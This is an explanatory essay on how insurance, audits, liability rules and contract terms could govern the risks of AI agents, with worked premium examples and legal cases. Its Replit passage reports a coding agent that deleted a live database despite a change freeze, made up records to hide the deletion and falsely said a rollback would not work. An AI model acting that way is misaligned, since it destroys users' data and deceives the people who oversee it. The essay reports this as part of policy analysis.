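# Insurance and audit as market mechanisms for governing AI agent risk

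## What insurers and auditors are supposed to do about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan, and then takes actions such as sending messages, moving money or changing software. Its mistakes can cause financial loss or other harm. Insurance and audit are two long-established commercial services that could help govern this risk. An insurer charges a premium and in return promises to pay for losses. An auditor examines how a firm built its agent and how the firm runs it. If insurers charge lower premiums to firms that do well in audits, firms have a financial reason to make their agents safer.

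### The firms behind an agent, and their losses

Most agents run on a general-purpose language model that another company trained. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. An agent builder turns one of their models into a product by adding tools, instructions and safeguards. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, names Cursor, ElevenLabs and Harvey as builders, and the bank JP Morgan Chase and the health-care group Kaiser Permanente as deployers. The remaining parties are the deployer's customers, and third parties who have no contract with any of these firms but can still be harmed by what the agent does. A firm can have more than one role; a bank that builds its own agent on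 a rented model is both builder and deployer.

Two incidents that Trout and colleagues list show that a business using AI can bear losses either through legal liability or directly. In 2022 Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy. The law later required the airline to honour it, so the customer's loss passed to the airline as the chatbot's deployer. In the other incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. The agent's user lost its own data, so it bore the loss without any lawsuit.

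Insurers sell first-party and liability cover separately. First-party cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or operations. Liability cover pays when someone the policyholder has harmed makes a claim, and it usually pays the legal costs too. A single incident can trigger both. For example, if an agent wipes a clinic's appointment book, the clinic has to rebuild its records, and a patient who missed treatment may sue.

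Which insurer pays for an accident also affects who can prevent the next one. In a Cato Institute article condensed from their 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compare two insurers that might pay for an injury from a faulty product. The victim's health insurer does not know which products its members buy, while the manufacturer's liability insurer asks about design, inspection and quality control because the answers affect how much it will have to pay in claims. The same reasoning suggests that the insurer of an AI agent's builder or deployer can do more about bad design than the insurer of a customer harmed by the agent.

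### How a pool of policies works

A firm with a 2% chance each year of losing $2 million because of its agent has an expected loss of $40,000 a year (2% of $2 million). In most years it loses nothing, but in a bad year it loses $2 million, which might put it out of business.

If an insurer covers a thousand such firms and their accidents are independent, it should expect about 20 losses a year, or $40 million. The standard deviation is about 4.4 losses, so in roughly two years out of three there will be between 16 and 24. With ten thousand firms, the standard deviation falls from 22% of expected losses to 7%. The insurer can therefore charge each firm $40,000, plus something for expenses, profit and the capital it keeps for bad years, and be fairly sure it can pay every claim. A reinsurer, which insures insurers, can take some of the remaining risk.

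This depends on the 2% being roughly right and on the accidents being independent. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of deployments use models from three providers, so a defect in one model could produce claims from a large part of the pool in the same week. Pooling by itself only changes who pays for the thousand firms' 20 accidents. To reduce that number, the insurer has to know what individual firms are doing.

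### Audits, certificates and who pays for them

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts. An auditor can determine whether an agent can send a payment above $10,000 without a person's approval, but "Is this agent safe?" is too vague to audit.

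Certification is a formal statement, from a body independent of the firm, that a product or company has met specified requirements. Accreditation is a statement that the certifier or auditor is itself competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Neither is a promise to pay. ISO/IEC notes that the assurance in a certificate "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". If a certified agent deletes a database, the owner needs an insurance policy, a warranty or a lawsuit to recover any money.

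Insurers and auditors use the word "party" differently. In insurance, a third party is an outsider who suffers harm. Auditors call an assessment third-party when an independent body carries it out. A first-party assessment is a firm's assessment of itself, even if the firm hires a consultant to do it under the firm's control.

| Seller | What it sells | Usual buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Access to a general-purpose model | Agent builders, and deployers that build their own agents |
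| Agent builder | A working agent | Deployers |
| Auditor | An examination against stated criteria, with a report | The builder, deployer or developer under examination |
| Certifier | A statement that an agent or company meets a standard | Mostly builders, who show it to customers |
| Accreditation body | Approval of auditors and certifiers | Auditors and certifiers |
| Insurer | Payment of covered losses up to a limit | Builders, deployers and frontier developers |
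| Reinsurer | Payment of part of an insurer's losses | Insurers |

Trout and colleagues point to the state of the audit market to explain why insurers are needed when auditors can already check agents. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK alone sell AI assurance, a broad term for services that check AI systems, but few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. These firms also have little to lose from passing a bad agent beyond possible damage to their reputation. An insurer that accepts the agent has to pay the claims, so it should care more about whether the audit was any good.

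The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, provides most of these services itself. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (Zeltser) reports that AIUC writes the AIUC-1 framework for agents, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The vendor picks its own auditor from those AIUC has accredited. According to the company in Insurance Journal (2025), audit results determine whether a firm can get cover and at what price. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC started with $15 million from investors who included a co-founder of Anthropic. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030. In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, on a joint certification,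 described in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan published in July 2026, has 37 authors. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works at AIUC, as do its co-founders, Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, and Tom Fehring. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI, universities, and AVERI, an institute that studies the auditing of AI. According to a note on the title pages, no author speaks for an employer, and authors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse every claim. Many of them would gain from the market the plan recommends.

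The paper is still worth using, because much of it concerns difficulties that a salesman would play down, including a warning that agents are becoming harder to insure. But its estimates need checking one by one. For example, it estimates that about $200 billion of American economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. To calculate this, AIUC took an International Monetary Fund forecast of the gains from AI and scaled it by a national "preparedness" score, which it raised from 0.77 to 0.79 for good insurance and lowered to 0.71 for bad. AIUC chose both shifts itself, and the calculation includes no measurement of how insurance affects the score.

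### From harm to a precaution

The incentive is supposed to travel in four steps. An agent causes harm. The law makes some firm pay for it. That firm has bought insurance, so the bill goes to an insurer, which sets the premium by how likely the bill is. The firm takes precautions to bring the premium down. (For first-party losses the legal step drops out, since the firm bears them anyway.)

Insurers have two self-interested reasons to take part. Once an insurer has sold a policy, each accident avoided saves it money. Before the sale, as Ben-Shahar and Logue point out, an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

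An example shows where this can fail. Suppose a deployer's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. A control costing $30,000 a year, such as a system that holds unusual payments until a person approves them, cuts the chance to 2% and the expected yearly loss from $100,000 to $40,000. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the firm's expected yearly cost is as follows.

| Situation | Without the control | With the control |
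|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $30,000 + $40,000 = $70,000 |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $100,000 | $30,000 + $100,000 = $130,000 |
| Full cover, with a lower premium for a verified control | $100,000 | $30,000 + $40,000 = $70,000, plus the audit |

The firm buys the control if it is uninsured, but not if it has full cover at a flat premium, because it would then spend $30,000 and the insurer would get the whole benefit. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. If the insurer can verify the control and cuts the premium from $100,000 to $40,000, the firm buys it again, provided the audit costs less than $30,000 a year. That limit applies however good the audit is, because $30,000 is all that remains of the $60,000 saving after the firm pays for the control.

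An insurer can give the firm a reason to adopt the control without an audit by covering only part of the loss. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) gives a similar example, in which a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. An insurer that cannot see the precaution can limit cover to $60,000, which leaves the policyholder with enough at stake, $40,000, to make the precaution worth buying. For the firm with the agent, the control lowers the chance of a $2 million loss by three percentage points, so the firm has to bear more than $1 million of that loss before the control pays for itself. Its expected costs are then the same $70,000, with no audit bill, but it still faces the kind of seven-figure loss it wanted insurance against. Some firms would find that share too much to bear, and Shavell accepts that partial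 cover will not always lead policyholders to take the precaution.

The insurer could also require the control in the policy but check for it only after a loss, refusing to pay if it was missing. Shavell shows that this gives essentially the same incentive as checking beforehand. It is also cheaper, since an insurer with a thousand policies and 20 losses a year makes 20 investigations instead of a thousand. But a firm that honestly misunderstood the requirement finds out only after it has lost $2 million.

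Adverse selection concerns which firms buy a policy, whereas moral hazard concerns what they do after buying it. If half of all applicants have the control and the insurer cannot tell which, it charges everyone the average expected loss, $70,000. Firms with the control are then paying $30,000 more than their risk warrants, so some of them leave. This raises the average risk of the remaining firms, so the insurer raises the premium and more of the careful firms leave. Eventually the insurer covers only careless firms, at $100,000 each. Trout and colleagues consider the danger high for agents, because two voice agents that give financial advice can look alike from outside while only one has good output filters and human oversight.

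Not every insurer tries to see that difference. The chief executive of Testudo, a competitor of AIUC, told Ross (2026) that his company can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors": the model provider, the business application and the business more broadly. Such a price can reward a firm for choosing a less risky use, but it probably can't reward the $30,000 control, which nobody could verify in an hour. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude prices do some good, because premiums still rise as a firm uses more AI. Economists distinguish the level of activity (how many miles someone drives) from the level of care (how cautiously they drive each mile), and crude prices affect only activity.

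So far, insurance and audit have only restored a control the firm would have bought without insurance. To make agents safer than that, insurance has to reach firms that would otherwise take too little care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes this the central condition and lists reasons uninsured firms might do so: competitive pressure, overconfidence, hope of a government bailout, or too few assets to pay for the harm they cause (legal scholars call such firms judgment-proof). Ignorance may be another reason, since Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers often know better than their customers how much a precaution is worth. Scholars disagree about whether AI insurers will get such firms to take more care. Trout was replying to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that lead firms to reduce the risk.

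A small agent builder with the same risk but only $500,000 in assets cannot lose more than it has. Cutting its chance of a loss by three percentage points is therefore worth only $15,000 to it, and it will not pay $30,000 for the control. An audited policy would improve on no insurance in this case, but the builder has little reason to want one. Going without insurance or the control costs it an expected $25,000 a year, and the people it harms bear the rest of the loss. The policy and the control together cost $70,000, plus the audit.

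Something else, such as a law or customers' demands, has to make the builder buy insurance. In Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, smaller AI vendors buy insurance because large companies will not sign contracts without it, and install safeguards because insurers will not cover them otherwise. For the builder with $500,000, insurance is worth buying if the contracts it wins this way add more to its yearly profit than $45,000 plus the price of the audit.

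## Making someone legally responsible for the harm

If the law never makes a firm pay for the harm its agent does to outsiders, a liability insurer has no risk to price and can't use discounts to reward precautions. The $30,000 control on unusual payments would save such a firm's victims $60,000 a year but save the firm nothing. An insurer's ability to improve safety therefore depends heavily on the rules that courts and legislatures write.

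### Three incidents and who paid

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page linked in the same reply gave the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Under that law, a business must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and it owes damages to a customer who loses money by reasonably relying on a careless statement.

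Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received the difference between the full and reduced fares, C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

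The award was small and the decision binds no other court, but an insurer would notice how little Moffatt had to prove. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care based on the wrong answer and the airline's weak excuses for it, without examining how the airline had tested the chatbot. If other courts do the same, good testing will help a deployer by preventing wrong answers, but it will help in court only if the deployer submits the test records.

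In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, so the loss seems to have been mostly time and trouble. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund "for the trouble". No court was involved, and Lemkin bore any loss the refund did not cover.

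If the data had been permanently lost, the contract would probably have decided who paid. Under the commercial agreement that Replit (2026) published seven months later, the company owes a customer at most what that customer paid in the 12 months before the incident, and nothing for lost profits or interrupted business. The terms in force in July 2025 may have differed. Under the published terms, a customer paying $3,000 a year could recover no more than $3,000 for a database that costs $2 million to rebuild. Replit fixed the fault by separating customers' test databases from their live ones after an embarrassing series of social media posts, without any legal claim. Concern for reputation can partly substitute for liability when the victim has a large audience.

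In March 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google, with which it had no contract, for defamation. It blamed AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Its sales staff had noticed customers cancelling in late 2024. According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land, former customers had read in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. AI Overviews are not agents, but an agent that sends messages or writes reports could do the same damage.

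The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River. The company first put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and three months later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested the company's figures. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. Wolf River has borne the loss so far. To shift such a loss to the publisher, a private company generally has to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure faces a much higher standard and has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

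American judges have started letting such claims go forward without deciding who should win. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge said the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of a similar case proceed in September.

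A German court has gone further. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that on 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach of its order to stop. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports that the court rejected this argument, much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's version of it. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final.

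### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often describe reasonable care with the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand: a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The payment control costs half as much as the harm it prevents, so a firm without it is negligent. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm its agent causes, no matter how careful the firm was. The table shows the firm's expected yearly cost under each rule, assuming all the harm falls on outsiders and courts make no mistakes.

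| Rule | Without the control | With the control | Harm left with victims when the firm has the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Negligence | $100,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $30,000 + $40,000 = $70,000 | $0 |

Both negligence and strict liability make the control worth buying. Under negligence, a court might hold a careless firm liable only for the accidents the control would have stopped, but the firm would still expect to pay $60,000, which is more than the control costs. The two rules differ in how many agents firms will run. A careful firm under negligence pays nothing toward the $40,000 of harm its agent still does each year, so it may deploy agents where the harm outweighs the benefit. Under strict liability, the firm pays for that harm and so has to weigh it against the benefit.

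Negligence and strict liability also differ in what insurance covers. If courts applied the Hand formula perfectly, a careful firm would never owe damages for negligence, and liability insurance would cover little besides its legal fees. In practice, the firm buys cover against mistakes by the court and by its own staff. The price of negligence cover therefore depends partly on what a judge will think of the firm's precautions, while the price of strict liability cover depends mostly on how often and how badly the agent fails, which engineers can test.

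Trout argues for strict liability for certain catastrophic harms because, where liability depends on fault, an insurer can get more for its money by paying for a good lawyer than for a safety measure. In cyber insurance, he says, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This may reduce the company's legal risk, but it also keeps the company from learning how the attackers got in.

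His precedent is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Insurers sent in inspectors, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. The fall is weak evidence for his argument, because machinery and the mix of jobs changed over the same period and the figure includes no comparison with places that kept the old rule.

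Strict liability also has drawbacks. A deployer pays even for accidents that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost, and it may drop an agent whose benefits go mostly to other people. If a clinic is liable for its agent's bad advice regardless of fault, but for its nurses' bad advice only when they were careless, it has a reason to use nurses even where the agent makes fewer mistakes. I expect this last objection to matter more for everyday errors, where courts can compare an agent with a competent professional, than for catastrophes, where they have nothing to compare it with.

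Product liability is a separate route, aimed at whoever made a defective product. In the United States, a design defect claim usually depends on whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, a test close to the one for negligence. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. Because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence, a court can order it to disclose documents, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows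 that it is likely. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence in some circumstances. It can't contract out of its liability to the injured person.

The directive would have helped none of the victims in the three incidents. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost data, except for property and data used only for professional purposes. Moffatt overpaid for a ticket, a purely financial loss. Lemkin's database belonged to a business, and Wolf River is a company complaining of harm to its reputation. The directive will matter when an agent gives someone the wrong dose of medicine or erases a family's photographs. Contracts and national negligence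 law will still govern most of what a business fears from its own agent.

### Contracts that leave the loss with the deployer

Replit's cap is typical of this business. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither side can recover more from the other than the previous 12 months' fees, and neither can recover anything for lost profits, revenue or data. The cap applies even to negligence and strict product liability. A deployer that pays $60,000 a year for model access and loses $2 million because of a defect in the model could recover at most 3% of its loss. If the loss consisted of deleted data, the deployer would probably recover nothing.

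Under Anthropic's terms, the customer is also responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its use, including whether a human should review them. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which builds a coding agent, goes further by disclaiming all liability for the consequences of a customer accepting output or failing to review it.

This division makes some sense, because a deployer knows what its agent is for and can require a signature for any payment above $10,000. But it assumes that the agent waits for human approval. Replit's documentation makes users responsible for approving the sensitive actions that the agent proposes, and Replit responsible for the surrounding software and the backups. In Lemkin's case, the agent ran the deletion commands without proposing them, during a freeze and against explicit instructions to wait for approval, and only Replit could have built the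 missing barrier.

Liability caps in a contract do not bind people who never signed it. If a clinic's agent cancels a patient's treatment, the patient can sue the clinic, the agent's builder and the model's developer, subject only to the rules above. But the contracts can make the deployer pay for those claims too. A business customer of Replit agrees to defend the company against any third-party claim that the customer's use of the platform "harms a third party", and to pay the resulting judgment, while the contract's cap protects only Replit. Vendors' promises to defend their customers mostly cover intellectual property. Anthropic will defend a customer accused of infringing copyright by using its model, but makes no similar promise about a deleted database or a cancelled operation.

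An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over its policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss, so any cap the policyholder accepted on the vendor's liability also limits what the insurer can recover. The deployer's insurer can therefore pay out $2 million and collect only $60,000 from the vendor whose defect caused the loss. The insurer can still reward deployers for adding controls or choosing a more reliable vendor, and a large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap. But each accident puts only weak pressure on the firm that trained the model, mostly through lost business. The vendor's liability clause determines how much of a loss will stay with the deployer, so anyone arranging cover for an agent should read it before choosing a limit.

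### What the state laws on frontier models leave out

The laws New York and Illinois have passed on frontier developers give injured people no new claim, so they don't offer a way around these contracts. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, which expressly rules out a private right of action. New York's RAISE Act also expressly rules one out. California's law leaves its penalties to the attorney general too, but it doesn't expressly bar private suits, and it lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

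A bar of this kind means that nobody can sue for a breach of the statute itself, but a person injured by a frontier model can still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. The new laws may supply evidence for such a claim. Large developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. A plaintiff could compare a developer's published promises with what it actually did, though it is still unclear how much weight courts will give a mismatch.

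The penalties are a poor substitute for liability. In Illinois they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the main duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. A first fine is therefore at most 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue, and the cap is the same whether the violation led to no harm or to $50 billion of it. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, came closer to tying payment to harm. As Trout notes, it would have more clearly assigned developers liability for certain catastrophes.

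### Harm larger than the firm

Suppose a court would hold a developer liable for all the harm its model causes. The firm is worth $2 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model causes $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $2 million a year, or 4% of the harm. A precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $25 million a year but the firm's expected payments by at most $1 million, so a firm that considers only its own costs won't buy it.

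The largest developers are worth far more than $2 billion, so only larger harms would exceed what they could pay. But Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, which no company could pay. A company's value also depends largely on the profits investors expect it to make. Those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe, and victims could collect much less than the company had been worth beforehand.

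**Punitive damages for near misses.** Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and one of Trout's co-authors on the market plan, wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have gone far worse. Punitive damages are added to compensation, and courts normally reserve them for outrageous conduct. Under Weil's proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the firm would pay for the harm it did and for the larger risk it took, before a catastrophe that could leave it unable to pay.

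The $2 billion firm leaves $48 million of expected harm a year unpaid. If it has a relevant near miss once every ten years on average, each one should cost it an extra $480 million ($48 million divided by 0.1). The firm could pay that, and the $5 million precaution would be well worth buying if it also made near misses rarer. If near misses come once in 50 years, the right sum is $2.4 billion, which is more than the firm is worth, so it again couldn't pay in full. The method works only when near misses are much more common than the disaster.

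Existing law is also an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, a punitive award of nine times that would be $90 million. At one near miss a decade, this adds $9 million a year to the firm's expected costs, under a fifth of what is needed. A near miss that injures nobody usually produces no lawsuit. A court would also have to quantify a catastrophe that did not occur, using evidence that the developer controls and now has a strong reason to hide.

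Weil's idea could also reward the wrong precaution. A filter that stops small accidents but leaves the large risk untouched would spare the firm large punitive damages, so courts would have to ask whether the small accidents and the large risk share a cause. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about punitive damages, since limiting or barring them would make AI liability easier to insure. Some states, including California, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so the firm would have to pay them itself there.

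**Compulsory insurance.** A law can instead require the firm to carry insurance for harm it could not afford to compensate. This works well at small scale. The agent builder with $500,000 in assets and a possible $2 million loss had little reason to buy insurance. If the law makes it carry a $2 million policy, and the insurer cuts the premium for a verified control, the builder gains $30,000 a year from the control, minus the price of the audit. Ordinary insurers can write a policy of that size. If none will cover the builder at a price it can afford, that suggests its agent is too risky.

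The insurance market limits how much cover a legislature can require for a $50 billion harm. Trout reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for lawsuits far smaller than the catastrophes experts warn about. If a legislature required $5 billion of cover, victims could collect $7 billion, including $2 billion from the firm's own assets. The expected payment would rise from $2 million to $7 million a year, or 14% of the expected harm. The $5 million precaution would save the firm and its insurer only $3.5 million, so they would still lose money by taking it. In this example, the policy and the firm's assets would have to total $10 billion for the precaution to break even.

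Trout therefore suggests that, if the industry does not form its own insurer, the government could require developers to carry catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to offer it through a joint pool. Nuclear power has long combined compulsory cover with shared and public funds. Trout expects a mandatory scheme to bring higher premiums and a more hostile relationship than a voluntary one. A mandate also has to define who counts as an insurer. Trout predicts that, left alone, the biggest AI companies will insure themselves through subsidiaries they own. Such a subsidiary would satisfy a carelessly drafted law without adding an independent check on the parent company, and perhaps without adding much money.

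### Licensed verifiers and a presumption of due care

Both of those remedies make firms pay for more of the harm. Under other proposals, private inspectors would set the standard of care in advance, and firms that met it would get some legal protection.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar but stricter proposal earlier. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would watch the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

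The non-profit organisation Fathom promotes a voluntary version. Trout and colleagues, who include Bri Treece of Fathom, write that under such proposals a government would grant revocable licences to "independent verification organisations", each of which would test AI products against its own standard. A developer or deployer whose product passes would be presumed to have met its duty of care. Under California's SB 813, a similar bill introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate the private bodies, and their certificate would help a developer defend itself against suits for personal injury or property damage.

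The effect of such a presumption depends on how much evidence it takes to overturn it. The injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the certificate adds little protection for the firm if ordinary evidence of carelessness can defeat the presumption. It adds a lot if the injured person needs unusually strong proof, and if no proof is enough, the firm is immune. The firm's gain comes largely from victims recovering less, so a presumption weak enough to be harmless may also be too weak to persuade firms to volunteer for certification.

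Critics worry that the certificate will replace liability with an easier test. In the running example, suppose the verifier's standard does not require the payment control, and the presumption defeats nine claims out of ten. The expected liability of a certified firm without the control falls from $100,000 a year to $10,000, and victims bear the other $90,000. The control still costs $30,000, so the firm will not buy it. The insurer now collects a premium of only about $10,000, which is too little to fund a meaningful discount or even an audit. Trout and colleagues, who favour standards, also warn that a legislature may lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game. They caution against displacing liability insurance with "a cruder proxy", such as blanket immunity in exchange for certification.

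Verifiers would be competing for clients as well, and the client gains most from the easiest test that still earns the presumption.

Defenders can reply that courts are not good at testing software. The tribunal in the Air Canada case ruled without evidence about the chatbot's design. Judgments also come years after a product's release, and, as Trout and colleagues point out, one ruling can change the duty of care for every firm an insurer covers. Insurers find this kind of shared risk the hardest to cover. A verifier can examine the system before anyone is hurt and revise its standard within months. If its standard does require the payment control, the firm installs it to get the certificate, which is the same result a perfect negligence rule would produce.

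I find the reply a convincing argument for clear standards and early testing, but a much weaker one for the presumption. Courts can treat a certificate as evidence of care without presuming anything from it. Trout and colleagues expect that under American common law a certificate will almost never decide a case by itself, but that the test records behind it will still help an insurer defend a careful policyholder. They add that in cybersecurity cases American courts look to a free framework from NIST, the government's standards agency, far more than to the international ISO standard, and they expect the same for AI. A firm that wants its audit to count in an American court should therefore map it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which it can do today without any new statute.

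A presumption is also a bad fit for the firm that could cause $50 billion of harm. That firm already expects to pay only 4% of the damage it risks, and legal protection would lower the share further. Workers' compensation offers a fairer trade. It protected employers from most injury lawsuits, but in return they had to pay injured workers regardless of fault, and most had to carry insurance to cover those payments. A legislature could similarly limit lawsuits against certified AI firms in exchange for guaranteed, insured payment to the people their agents harm. The insurer would then still lose money whenever the verifier passed a bad agent.

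## Deciding what the policy covers

When a firm is liable for its agent's mistake, its insurer pays only if the wording of a policy covers the loss. Insurers wrote most of the policies now in force without agents in mind. When such a policy pays for an AI loss without mentioning AI, insurers call it silent coverage. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that traditional policies absorbed these losses "because nothing in those policies said otherwise".

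### An agent's loss under older policies

Businesses buy separate policies for separate kinds of trouble, so the insurer that pays for an agent's mistake depends on the kind of harm.

| Policy | What it usually pays for | An agent's mistake that might fit | Likely argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches, damaged systems, interrupted business | The agent leaks customer records or wipes a database | Does harm done with a valid password count? |
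| Professional liability (also called errors and omissions) | Clients' financial losses from bad advice, services or software | The agent gives a client the wrong tax deadline | Was the agent's answer part of the insured service? |
| General liability | Bodily injury, damage to physical property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | The agent publishes a false claim about a competitor | Is lost data "property"? (Usually not.) |
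| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's managers | Shareholders sue because managers exaggerated what the agent could do | Did the managers know the claims were false? |

Different types of insurance overlap in what they cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform whose failure disrupts a supply chain and could lead to a claim under either cyber or property cover.

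Moffatt's loss was purely financial, so a similar claim belongs under professional liability, although C$812 is below most deductibles. A defamation claim like Wolf River's would usually come under general liability, or under media liability if the defendant is a publisher. Lemkin's deleted database is harder to place. Nobody sued, no intruder broke in, and the agent had permission to use the database. A cyber policy would help only if it covered accidental deletion as well as attacks. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports the same doubt about whether insurance covers business disruption when an agent misuses access its owner gave it.

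Silent coverage also leaves the risk unpriced, because an insurer that does not know about an agent charges nothing extra for it. The deployer pays the same premium for full cover with or without the payment control from the earlier example, so it has no financial reason to buy the control.

Insurers know little about how much of this risk they hold. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the think tank CSIS, reports that the association admitted most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI. Trout and colleagues add that claims are spread among the cyber, professional and general liability departments, so no one department sees enough of them to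 learn how agents fail.

### What the exclusions remove

An exclusion is a policy clause that removes a kind of loss from coverage. The best-known AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. The office drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. Its generative AI exclusions took effect in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to use them.

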